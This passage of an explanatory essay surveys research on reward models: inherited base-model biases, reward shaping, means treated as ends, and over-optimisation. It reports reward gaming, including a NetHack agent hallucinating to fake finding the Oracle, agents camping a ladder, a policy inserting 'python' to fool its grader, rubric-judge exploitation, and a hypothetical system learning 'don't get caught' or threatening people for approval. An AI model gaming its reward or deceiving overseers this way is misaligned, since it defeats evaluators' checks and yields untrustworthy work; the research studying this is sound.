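To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", then compared it with the original. The measure ranked all ten words highest. When they compared the small Llama with the small Gemma, a higher score meant that a token was more strongly associated with Llama. Of 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, after a pair of asterisks used for formatting. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion weights,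 and the gap mostly grew with model size.

A high probability for "Freedom" is a prediction that a person or an assistant would answer that way, not approval of the answer. Fine-tuning somehow turns a model that predicts answers into one that scores them, and the researchers say that finding out exactly how will take tools that examine the network's internal workings.

### The same data on different bases

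The reward models discussed so far were built by other people and differed in many ways. For a controlled test, Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. When training on the set of about 77,000 comparisons, they saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and used each copy to score the full vocabulary.

The gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved copies. Each step used 16 comparisons, so the models had seen at most 64,000 by the fourth copy and hadn't finished their first pass through the data. The gap then stayed roughly the same for the rest of training, which included a complete second pass.

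The words whose scores changed most show the two models converging from opposite sides. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "marriages" and "families" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision".

The researchers also varied the amount of data, using between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second collection. The choice of collection made little difference, but more comparisons narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma. It took roughly 100,000 to mitigate it.

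That figure doesn't apply to other base models. In an exploratory run, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the Llama-based model didn't narrow during training, even after 106,000 comparisons, and may have widened.

A pair of reward models from another group had a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their training method keeps the base model's word-predicting layer and penalises changes that would damage its ability to write, so it could easily preserve the base model's biases too. The original "freedom" and "love" models, the most memorable example in this research, belong to the same series and are therefore probably a favourable case for finding inherited biases.

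### Where the result is weaker

The controlled runs give good evidence that reward models inherit something, but weaker evidence of how persistent the inheritance is. The models had only 2 to 3 billion weights, and the runs used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The run that trained Gemma to favor authority used a learning rate 20 times higher and made 50 passes through its data instead of two. A developer who trained all the weights, or trained harder, might close the gap between base models sooner. But the ten models from other developers had up to 27 billion weights and still differed by base model.

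The runs also started from instruction-tuned models. The test of word probabilities shows that the tendency already existed after pretraining alone, but instruction tuning could have strengthened or weakened it before training on comparisons began. It is therefore safer to say that the full effect was inherited from the instruction-tuned models than from pretraining.

One-word answers are a bigger worry, since nobody trains a chatbot to give them. Christian and colleagues found similar patterns in 2025 in answers of up to nine or so tokens, which they produced with a technique borrowed from research on tricking chatbots. But a reward model's preferences among single words can evidently reverse in longer text. In a study by Elle (2026), reward models scored isolated words exclusive to African American Vernacular English higher than words exclusive to Standard American English, yet they often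 penalised the dialect in full passages of reasoning, depending on the task and the model.

Swapping base models also can only detect differences between the bases. Llama, Gemma and Qwen all learned from huge collections of online text, and those collections must overlap. If all three absorbed the same prejudice, their reward models would share it and the comparison would not reveal it. In that respect, the measured gap probably understates what pretraining contributes.

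The researchers did not train a policy against any of these reward models. They argue that the biases would reach a finished chatbot because they affect the top-scoring answers. The formula for penalised training makes this plausible, but they didn't measure the size of the effect.

### Biases that come from the labels

The "freedom" and "love" models share a bias that could have come from the comparisons they were trained on. Both gave very low scores to words such as "homosexuals" and "blacks" as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear disproportionately in answers that labellers rejected as unsafe, so the reward models learned to penalise the words themselves. This is likely, but the bias could also have come from pretraining, because online text contains plenty of hostility towards these groups.

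Reward models' bias about answer length probably doesn't come mainly from pretraining, because changing the preference data reversed it. Older reward models tended to favour long answers, so developers curated the training comparisons to remove that preference. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that several newer models have the opposite bias. When a language model padded correct answers to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477, these reward models became more likely to prefer a wrong answer to the correct one.

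Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, three of which allow a rough comparison between the influence of the base model and the influence of everything else. The company Skywork trained two of them, using the same process on a Llama base and a Qwen base. The research institute AllenAI trained the third, using its own process on a Llama base of the same size.

| Measure | Skywork on Llama | Skywork on Qwen | AllenAI on Llama |
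|---|---|---|---|
| How often it preferred a user's wrong answer to the right one | 31% | 24% | 58% |
| Correlation between the confidence it rewarded and being correct | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

The first measure includes only questions that the reward model got right when the user suggested nothing. Changing the base model moved the rate by 7 percentage points, and changing the training process moved it by 27. So flattery, at least in this form, seems to depend more on how the developer trains the reward model than on the base model.

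The second measure is whether a reward model prefers "confidence: high" after a correct answer and "confidence: low" after a wrong one, as a good reward model should. Here the pattern reversed, and the two Skywork models were further apart than the two Llama-based ones. Three models are too few for firm conclusions, but the results suggest that how much comes from pretraining differs for each bias.

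The Qwen-based model also improved a lot without retraining. When Fein and colleagues removed the directions associated with stated confidence from its hidden states, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39. The network apparently contained better information about which answers were correct than its scores reflected, because a crude bias toward confident language distorted them. The same technique failed on flattery because it couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right.

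All five reward models penalised expressions of uncertainty. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but" or similar wording in front of a correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6 per cent on average. This result alone doesn't show whether the models learned this from labellers who preferred confident answers or inherited it from their base models.

Another way to look for inheritance is to find comparisons where a trained reward model still contradicts the human label. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) did this in *SEAL*, using a public dataset from Anthropic. In the parts of the data where language models' labels differed from the human ones, the reward model contradicted the human choice 26 per cent of the time. These contradictions may reflect the influence of pretraining, but Revel and colleagues trace them to confusing entries in the dataset, where the human may just have picked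 the worse answer.

### Whose opinions get the high scores

The words "freedom" and "love" don't identify any particular group of people. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with surveys of people. For each multiple-choice question, Elle converted a reward model's scores for the possible answers into percentages, as if the model were a population, and measured how closely those percentages matched people's answers. A result of 1 is a perfect match.

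The model closest to the full set of respondents in one dataset scored 0.930, and the furthest scored 0.732. These levels are hard to interpret because they depend on the scale of the models' reward scores. With two options, reward scores of 1 and 0 become 73 and 27 per cent, while scores of 10 and 0 become almost exactly 100 and 0 per cent, even though both pairs favour the same answer. Reward models differ widely in scale. Among the ten that Christian and colleagues examined in 2025, the variance of the reward scores ranged from under 0.001 to about 12.

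For each reward model, Elle ranked 60 demographic groups by how well the model matched their answers to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.67 across models, with the highest correlation for income groups (0.91) and almost none for citizenship (0.05). The best-matched people were from the American South and had less formal education.

The seven models had various base models and label sources, so the common order must come from something they share or from the way the test works. Elle's data can't separate these two explanations. The models were less consistent on stereotypes. One regularly gave its top score to stereotyped sentences, while some others showed no particular preference.

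Elle also tried telling the reward models which group to represent, for example by adding a short description of the person answering. These instructions barely helped, and most models matched a group better without them. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones, especially judges that follow written criteria, may respond better to such instructions.

### Honesty and kindness in the policy

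Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied what happens to the policy. They used a task from psychology in which someone asks an expert about a cake they baked. The language model is told how many stars the expert would give the cake and picks what the expert would say from eight options. People who want to be both honest and kind often describe a one-star cake as "not amazing".

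A mathematical model of politeness, originally fitted to people's choices, assigns each possible remark a total utility:

$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}$$

The first part is how well the listener can work out the true rating, the second is how good the remark makes the listener feel, and the third is how well the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The weights $\omega$ and the projected balance, which runs from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information, are both estimated from the choices.

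Murthy and colleagues trained policies using every combination of two starting models (Qwen and Llama, both instruction-tuned), two preference datasets and two methods (DPO and PPO). The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. After that, the Qwen policies still put more weight on information than the Llama policies did, and less on the impression they gave. Training on a dataset that emphasises harmlessness increased the weight on the listener's feelings, while training on one designed around truthfulness and following instructions increased the weight on information. Neither dataset eliminated the difference between the Qwen and Llama policies.

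The exception was the projected balance. Under DPO, which has no separate reward model, it went almost to 1 for the Qwen policies but stayed lower for the Llama ones. Under PPO, it ended up near 0.7 for all four combinations of starting model and dataset. Every PPO run used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which is built on Llama 3, and this may have pulled the different policies towards the balance it rewards. But PPO itself might also have caused the convergence. Repeating the runs with a second reward model would test this by showing whether the policies settle at a different balance.

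### An agent with nothing else to go on

A chatbot's policy is also pretrained, which makes the evaluator's influence hard to isolate. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023), an older experiment, avoided this problem by using a learner that had never been trained on language. It trained this agent to play NetHack, a difficult computer game in which the player explores a dungeon, fights monsters and collects treasure.

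NetHack sometimes displays short messages such as "The door opens." The researchers collected these messages from recorded games and showed them in pairs to Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion weights, which chose the more promising message or neither. They then trained a small reward model on these choices. It read messages letter by letter and had no pretraining, so it could get Llama 2's knowledge of dungeons only through the choices.

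An agent trained only on this reward scored higher in the game than one trained on the score itself. The score-trained agent hurried downstairs, where the monsters are more dangerous. The other agent fought more, gained experience and lived longer, much as a human player would, and it was less likely to kill its pet. It also earned rewards for opening doors. Opening a door has no value in itself but often leads somewhere useful, and Klissarov and colleagues remark that this makes their reward resemble a value function.

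An evaluator's priors can steer a learner that doesn't share them. But some of the help didn't come from Llama 2. The reward for a message shrank each time it reappeared during a game, which encouraged variety, and the standard prompt mentioned gold, monsters and stairs. The agent still played well without those hints. Llama 2 had also been fine-tuned on human preferences, so its choices reflected more than pretraining.

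The prompt strongly affected the agents' behaviour. A prompt for collecting gold produced an agent that collected 106 per cent more gold, and a prompt for combat produced an agent that killed 150 per cent more monsters.

Small changes in wording could also have unintended effects. In one task the agent had to find the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon, and it received both Llama 2's reward and a reward for success. It succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, mostly without leaving the first level. It had learned to kill a yellow mould, eat the corpse and hallucinate, so that some nearby monster eventually looked like the Oracle. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the episode, explains that the game counted a success whenever the Oracle's symbol appeared next to the agent. With a reworded prompt that meant nearly the same thing, the agent went down the stairs and looked for the real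 Oracle.

Later systems have kept the basic idea. Motif needed a collection of recorded games from an agent already trained on the score. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, removed that requirement by having a language model label the agent's own experience as it played. The model could label only about 810,000 messages over 2 billion steps, a tiny fraction of what the agent saw, yet the agent matched Motif's performance. *MaestroMotif* (2024) used a newer Llama to produce a separate reward for each of several skills. The prompt also told Llama that its top priority was to refuse to anger the player's god.

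A NetHack agent starts with no learned preference about doors that could compete with even a weak preference in the evaluator, whereas a chatbot's policy already has tendencies of its own. A direct test would train one policy twice, once against each of the controlled reward models from Christian and colleagues, and check whether its longer answers drift towards freedom or towards love. The saved models are public, so the experiment needs little more than computing time.

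## Whether a reward model acts as a drive or as a learned value

The NetHack agent received reward for opening doors because Llama 2 predicted that doors would lead somewhere useful. In a person, a prediction like that would belong to the critic, and finding enough empty rooms would weaken it. But the agent's training used Llama 2's prediction as the reward itself, so finding empty rooms couldn't correct it.

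Any reward model is hard to classify as a drive or a learned value. It is learned, like the critic in a human brain, but the policy's training treats its output as final, as if it came from an innate drive.

### Built like a critic, used like a drive

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Millidge argues that human learned values and AI reward models are built in similar ways. Nobody lives long enough to experience the reward in every situation, so Millidge argues that the brain learns a "reward model", which predicts the reward from the cortex's representation of a situation. In an AI reward model, a linear head on a language model's hidden state does much the same job.

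Both also generalise by similarity. Millidge speculates that empathy starts this way. If a brain represents another person's pain much as it represents its own, a predictor trained only on the brain's own pain will also respond to the other person's.

The term "reward model" refers to two different roles. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes uses "learned value function", "learned reward model" and "learned critic" for the same part of a brain-like system, which he contrasts with the ground-truth reward function. Chatbot developers use "reward model" for the component that issues the reward. In the comments, Byrnes defines a reward function as whatever function occupies a particular slot in the learning algorithm. By that definition, a chatbot's reward model is a reward function, even though it is learned.

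| Evaluator | Where its content comes from | What corrects it | Does it keep acting after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innate drive | The genome, sometimes with help from learned predictors | Natural selection, over generations | Yes, for life |
| Human critic | Past rewards, generalised through learned concepts | Prediction errors, whenever reward differs from the estimate | Yes, and it keeps learning |
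| Reward model | Pretraining text, then comparisons or written criteria | Developers, when they retrain it | Usually not, because the finished chatbot runs without it |
| AI critic network | Pretraining, then the rewards that the current policy receives | Prediction errors, throughout training | Usually not |

The difference in the last column affects how long a mistake lasts. Someone who moves abroad still gets hungry, and hunger keeps correcting their opinion of the local food. A reward model normally stops scoring a chatbot when training ends, so any tendencies it gave the chatbot remain until developers train the chatbot again.

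### Where a learner can unlearn a prejudice

Programmers encountered the practical difference between reward and value when they began adding extra rewards to speed up learning, a technique called reward shaping. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, and collected the reward whenever it was heading towards the goal.

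Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the mistake with a row of four positions. The learner loses 1 point for each move along the row and earns 100 for the final move to the goal. If every forward move also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward is worth 2 points and a step back is worth −1. The learner can then gain 1 point per round trip by going forward and back forever, so reaching the goal is no longer worth it. Subtracting 3 points for every step back fixes this, because a round trip then loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

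Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe in general. The programmer gives each situation a number, called its potential and written $\Phi$ (phi), and pays the learner for changes in potential:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Adding a bonus of this form never changes which policies are best. To see why, let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total reward that follows if the learner takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and acts perfectly afterwards. With the bonus, this becomes

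$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Every action available in $s$ loses the same amount, so the best action is still the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus can make a worse policy come out on top, unless the programmer knows something more about the environment. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless too.)

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) links the bonus to priors. It compares a learner that receives the bonus with one that receives no bonus but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to its estimate for every action in $s$. Given the same experiences, the two make the same corrections to their estimates. They also behave identically if they choose actions by the differences between their estimates, as nearly all learners do.

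Suppose a learner can eat at the Harbour, where a meal is worth 10, or at the Garden, where a meal is worth 4. It has a prejudice worth 20 in favour of the Garden. The learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting, and for now the learner visits the Garden regularly whatever its estimates are. The prejudice can be a starting estimate, a potential that adds 20 when the learner enters the Garden and subtracts 20 when it leaves, or a bonus of 20 added to the reward for every meal there. The table shows how much the learner expects from going to the Garden.

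| Visits so far | Prejudice in the starting estimate | Prejudice as a potential | Prejudice in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 18 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 21 |
| Many | 4 | 4 | 24 |

After two visits, a learner with the prejudice in its starting estimate or as a potential rates the Garden below the Harbour. A learner with the prejudice in its reward grows more convinced of it with every meal. This isn't an estimation error, because the Garden does bring that learner a reward of 24.

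A reward model's biases behave like the prejudice in the reward. If a reward model adds 0.3 to any answer that praises freedom, the policy keeps the 0.3. When a chatbot answers a question and stops, a potential-based bonus adds up to the same total for every possible answer, even if the policy receives it token by token. Any bias that separates two answers to the same question therefore isn't potential-based, and it can change which answer is best.

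People may not outgrow every prior their critics start with, because they may have too little experience to correct it. At a learning rate of 0.01, the learner would need 98 visits to the Garden before it preferred the Harbour, and few people try a restaurant, let alone a career, that many times.

A prejudice against something can last even longer. Suppose the learner starts with an estimate of 0 for the Harbour and always goes where it expects the better meal. It will always eat at the Garden and never learn how good the Harbour is. Wiewiora notes that when starting estimates are too low, the time a learner needs to find the goal even once may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If they are too high, and actions have predictable results, the time grows much more slowly.

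People sometimes arrange this on purpose. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, which he calls "deliberate incomplete exploration". Some people with an opioid addiction go further and take naltrexone, which in effect changes their reward function to match their learned values.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found on a 25-by-25 grid that even a perfect potential may help a learner little if its other starting estimates are unsuitable. When the potential equals the true value of each situation, the best action has a shaped value of 0 and every other action has a negative one. A learner that starts with all its estimates above 0 will rate each untried action above the best one it knows, so it has to try them all.

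Wiewiora's proof also assumes that the learner stores its estimates in a table, and he left continuous situations for later work. In a neural network, a prejudice about the Harbour could fade without the learner going there, or return after the learner had lost it. So the equivalence is a reason to expect a human critic, or the critic network in a chatbot's training, to lose its initial biases where rewards keep arriving, but it doesn't guarantee that all of them will disappear.

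### How means get into the reward

A reward model is trained on people's choices, and those choices largely express value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. Alice may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them but choose them for her health, and the assistant can't tell which from her choice alone. It should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she wants to be healthy.

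The usual method of reward learning ignores the second possibility. Suppose someone compares two steps from the same situation, one leading to $s_1$ and the other to $s_2$. If they choose by what they expect to follow, they prefer the first step with probability $\sigma(V(s_1) - V(s_2))$, where $V$ is their value function and $\sigma$ is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The method assumes that this probability is $\sigma(\hat r(s_1) - \hat r(s_2))$, where $\hat r$ is the reward to be learned. With enough comparisons, $\hat r$ can fit the choices only if it equals $V$ plus a constant, so the method learns the person's value function and treats it as their reward.

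To show what can follow, Marklund and colleagues built an environment with three situations and two actions.

| Situation | True reward | Result of "move" | Result of "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | The means, with probability $\epsilon$; otherwise no change | No change |
| Means | −1 | The end | No change |
| End | $M$ | The common state | The common state |

Let $M$ be 20 and $\epsilon$ be 1/50. An agent that always moves spends 50 steps on average in the common state, loses 1 at the means, gains 20 at the end and starts again. It therefore nets 19 units per 52 steps, or 0.365 per step, the best any policy can do.

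Someone who understands this environment will value the means highly, because the end is one step away. If the common state counts as 0, the end is worth 20 minus the average of 0.365 per step, or 19.635. The means is worth 1.365 less, or 18.27.

Suppose developers train an agent with those values as its reward. If it keeps moving, it collects 18.27 and 19.635 once each every 52 steps, about 0.73 per step. If it stops at the means, it collects 18.27 every step. It therefore goes to the means and stays there, earning a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest average possible in this environment.

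A much smaller confusion is enough. Marklund and colleagues consider rewards that mix the true reward with the value function:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of value in the mixture (and has nothing to do with the penalty weight in chatbot training).

| Share of value, $\beta$ | Learned reward at the means | Learned reward per step if the agent keeps moving | Learned reward per step if it stays at the means | True reward per step of the agent's choice |
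|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.37 | −1 | 0.37 |
| 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.38 | −0.04 | 0.37 |
| 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.93 | −1 |
| 1 | 18.27 | 0.73 | 18.27 | −1 |

The agent behaves perfectly until the share of value reaches about 7 per cent, then abruptly behaves as badly as it can.

The same values would be harmless if used as a potential. The agent would get a reward of 18.27 for arriving at the means, nothing extra for staying there, and a penalty of 19.635 for going from the end back to the common state. These rewards and penalties cancel over a full round, so the agent would keep moving. People's opinions about what leads to what become dangerous here because the agent is rewarded repeatedly for being in a promising situation, when it should be rewarded only for getting there.

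Innate drives have the same flaw. Marklund and colleagues point to work, by Singh among others, on why evolution would make food and play rewarding in themselves when they affect fitness only indirectly. Evolution turned sweetness from a means into an end, for example, because that made learning faster. A reward model therefore resembles a drive in content as well as in role, since both can contain old judgements about what tends to be useful, which the learner can't revise.

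### How far the result applies to language models

Marklund and colleagues prove three theorems, and each depends on assumptions that chatbot training meets only in part.

| Result | Assumptions | Fit with chatbot training |
|---|---|---|
| Even slight mixing of value into reward leads to the worst outcome | The three-situation environment, with a large enough $M$ and a small enough $\epsilon$; an agent that perfectly maximises average learned reward for ever | Poor for single answers, closer for an agent that works without a fixed end |
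| Reward learning recovers value in place of reward | Unlimited comparisons of single steps from the same situation, which together link all situations; people who choose by anticipated reward | Labellers do compare answers to the same question, but their comparisons are limited and don't link one subject to another |
| Reward learning leads to the worst outcome | Both sets of assumptions, and people whose estimates of value are correct | Poor, for the same reasons |

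The conditions on $M$ are mild in the last case. With $\epsilon$ at 1/50, an agent trained on pure value gets stuck if the end is worth even slightly more than 1.02. If labellers compare longer stretches of behaviour, the method recovers a mixture of reward and value instead of value alone.

The trap hardly exists for a chatbot that answers one question, because the policy gets one score and the episode ends, so it can't linger in a promising situation. A labeller may still make a judgement of value by preferring an answer because it will help the reader next week. A developer should want the answer scored by its likely consequences.

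The trap is a better fit for systems that act over many steps. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must cross a ladder to reach a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward already paid it for being close. (In *Private Eye*, another agent moved back and forth under a suspect's window. Marklund and colleagues think that the learned reward there partly paid for nearly catching the suspect, which is a different fault.)

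They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask such patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer, until they no longer need treatment. A reward model trained on comparisons of therapists' transcripts would probably reward the one-minute exercise. Since a cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, the AI might earn the most reward by repeating the exercise indefinitely. A developer would notice and fix this case, but there may be others that are harder to notice.

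Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) give a more reassuring account of people's choices in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, arguing that people judge a decision by comparing it with the best one available. Suppose two routes each take two steps and each step has a reward of −1, but one route follows the best path and the other leaves the traveller 4 units worse off than the best path would. Under the usual account, which counts only the reward along the way, the routes are equal, yet most people would prefer the one that follows the best path. In earlier work, Knox and colleagues found that their account fitted a set of real human preferences better.

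The quantity that people would then be expressing is the optimal advantage:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action in any situation and negative for every other. In the environment with the means and the end, moving scores 0 everywhere, while staying at the means scores −1.365. An agent trained on these scores would keep moving and earn as much reward as possible. Knox and colleagues show that this holds in general because using the exact optimal advantage as the reward amounts to adding a potential-based bonus in which the potential is the true value.

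When both options start from the same situation, the two accounts of human choice predict the same preferences, because the value of the starting point cancels out. Such comparisons show how much better one action is than another, but they don't determine the overall level of the scores in each situation. For the same reason, adding 100 to a reward model's score for every recipe doesn't change its loss.

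That level determines whether the agent behaves well. Knox and colleagues found that errors in the learned scores change the outcome only if the best action in some situation has a nonzero score. The amount of damage depends on whether the agent can collect a positive total each time it goes round a loop. If it can, it may circle forever, like the cyclist. Their experiments used simulated preferences, so they don't show how often human labels would produce such loops.

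Chatbot developers usually avoid the problem, perhaps unintentionally, by treating each reply as a complete task, even in the middle of a long conversation. This amounts to setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0. Only the differences between scores for replies to the same conversation then matter, not the overall level of the scores. If the scores are advantages, choosing the highest-scoring reply is right even without considering later turns. The problem returns if a developer scores every turn of a long task and adds up the scores.

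*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes what may be a more direct remedy, a method that assumes people choose by the reward so far plus the value of where they end up. It learns the two functions separately, so a developer could train the policy on the reward alone. Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method will separate the two perfectly, and they prove that a small amount of remaining mixing is enough to do the damage, though only in their own example. They also admit that their definition of mixing is probably too strict to hold exactly in real systems.

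### Under-sculpting and over-sculpting

Byrnes argues that continuing to correct everything has a downside too, even if a prior in the reward is so hard to remove. He thinks of a brain as running two learning algorithms at all times. One learns facts, such as that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other changes desires, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he calls the second "sculpting" because it keeps shaping desires to match the reward function more closely. The essay is about a future kind of AI that would learn as brains do, but the dilemma is more general.

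If sculpting continues for long enough, the system comes to want whatever the reward function rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. For example, if part of the reward is human approval, a sufficiently capable system could get more of it by threatening the human's family. Byrnes doesn't think stopping early is enough to prevent this, because the system may learn the bad desire first. If it loses reward when someone catches it misleading them, "don't get caught" is at least as easy to learn as "don't mislead", and it is more directly connected to that person's annoyance.

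If sculpting stops, the system keeps whatever desires it has at that point, which depend on the order of its experiences and perhaps on its random starting weights. Byrnes considers this a minor problem compared with what happens to the concepts behind the desires. A system that wants "human flourishing" will eventually meet a situation in which some of the things it associates with flourishing conflict. A person in that position can imagine the situation from several angles and see how they feel about it, which engages their innate drives, whereas the AI has only its old associations to guide it.

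Byrnes thinks that human social instincts depend on selectively stopping the correction of a predictor. He doubts that the kind of empathy Millidge describes would last in a predictor that never stopped learning, because it would eventually learn that another person's stubbed toe doesn't hurt. He proposes that the predictor behind compassion learns only when the senses detect another person, but keeps producing reactions the rest of the time. This would explain why most people don't gradually learn to cheat their absent friends. The same arrangement can preserve a phobia. If the thought of a spider is enough to set off alarm, the brain doesn't register that a garden spider was harmless, so the fear can survive thousands of encounters.

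A predictor of this kind may be the closest thing in a brain to a reward model. It is learned, its output helps determine the reward, and it changes only on certain occasions. The predictor for compassion changes whenever the person is with other people, whereas a reward model changes when a developer pays for new comparisons.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that "under" and "over" suggest a right amount in between, although a system can have both problems at once. Training against a frozen reward model can cause both. The reward model is no longer updated towards what people want, so accidents of its base model and early labels persist, as the gap between Llama and Qwen did. Meanwhile, training keeps fitting the policy to the reward model, including its mistakes. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this. Byrnes treats that penalty as a separate matter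 because it restrains behaviour and he is concerned with desires, but he grants that the distinction is blurry for chatbots.

A developer can also retrain the reward model regularly on the current policy's answers. If the policy has learned to exploit a mistake, labellers can mark those answers down, and the next reward model will score them lower. This makes the reward model more like a human critic, which later evidence keeps correcting. Van Roy argues for learning about the reward continually, using the example of King Midas, whose wish would have done less harm if the genie had asked whether he wanted his food to turn to gold too.

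However, retraining usually corrects a reward model with more human judgements. A person's critic is corrected by how good the dinner turned out to be, but a labeller who approves a piece of legal advice seldom learns whether it held up in court. Each round of retraining brings the reward model closer to the labellers' judgement, including what they habitually overlook, so further rounds won't correct errors that labellers can't see.

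Early accidents can also survive retraining. The new reward model often starts from the same base model as the old one, so it inherits the same leanings. The new comparisons also cover only answers that the current policy gives. If the original reward model trained the policy to avoid some good kind of answer, labellers may never see one, so their choices can't bring it back. The policy is then like the learner that assigns no value to the Harbour's meals and never goes there.

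## What happens when training pushes hard on the evaluator

Early in training against a fixed reward model, most changes that raise a policy's score also improve its answers. Once the policy has made those changes, more of the remaining ways to raise the score exploit the reward model's mistakes. The score then keeps rising while the true quality of the answers levels off or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

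### True quality rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of what happens as a policy is optimised harder against a reward model. Paying people to score answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on its judgements. They then optimised a policy against one of the small models and treated the large model's score as the truth.

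They tried reinforcement learning and a simpler method, best-of-$n$, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. The gain in true score, $R$, followed a different formula for each:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, so it measures how far optimisation has gone. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation drags it back down. (Neither has anything to do with the learning rate or the penalty weight.) For best-of-$n$, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With made-up values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.2 for $\beta$, the curve looks like this:

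| Distance $d$ | Answers to choose from | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 147 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | about 200 billion | 0 |

Best-of-$n$ would seldom get far past this peak, because nobody generates 24 million answers to one question. Reinforcement learning changes the policy at every step and can move it much further from the starting model. In these runs, the usual penalty for drifting from that model worked like stopping early and didn't raise the true score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

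Ordinary noise can't explain why true quality falls. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus unrelated noise, both following bell curves with the same spread. On average, half of any gain in the score is then real, so when a policy's score rises by 4 points, its true quality rises by 2 and never falls. A fall requires another kind of mistake, such as one that is rare in ordinary answers but that the policy can learn to trigger.

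Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reached a similar view after reviewing 58 studies of faulty rewards. If an evaluator wrongly accepts a share $\rho^+$ of bad answers and wrongly rejects a share $\rho^-$ of good ones, at random, the useful signal shrinks by the factor

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Flipping 40 per cent of rewards gives a $J$ of 0.2, so the signal is a fifth as strong but still favours correct answers. In one experiment, a Qwen model trained with rewards flipped on 40 per cent of questions scored 72 per cent on a maths test, against 76 per cent with clean rewards. In another, the evaluator wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The policy learned to include the word, and its accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent instead of 85.6 per cent.

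### Measurements on current evaluators

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, using another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to mark its answers against rubrics. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the Qwen model improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's marks kept rising throughout.

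The researchers also had three stronger models check the criteria that GPT-4o-mini judged the policy to have newly satisfied. All three rejected 39 per cent of these new credits early in training and 65 per cent by the end. Often the answer contained only one of two things the criterion required. When a stronger judge graded the policy during training, the rejected share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent, and the HealthBench score was still rising when training stopped.

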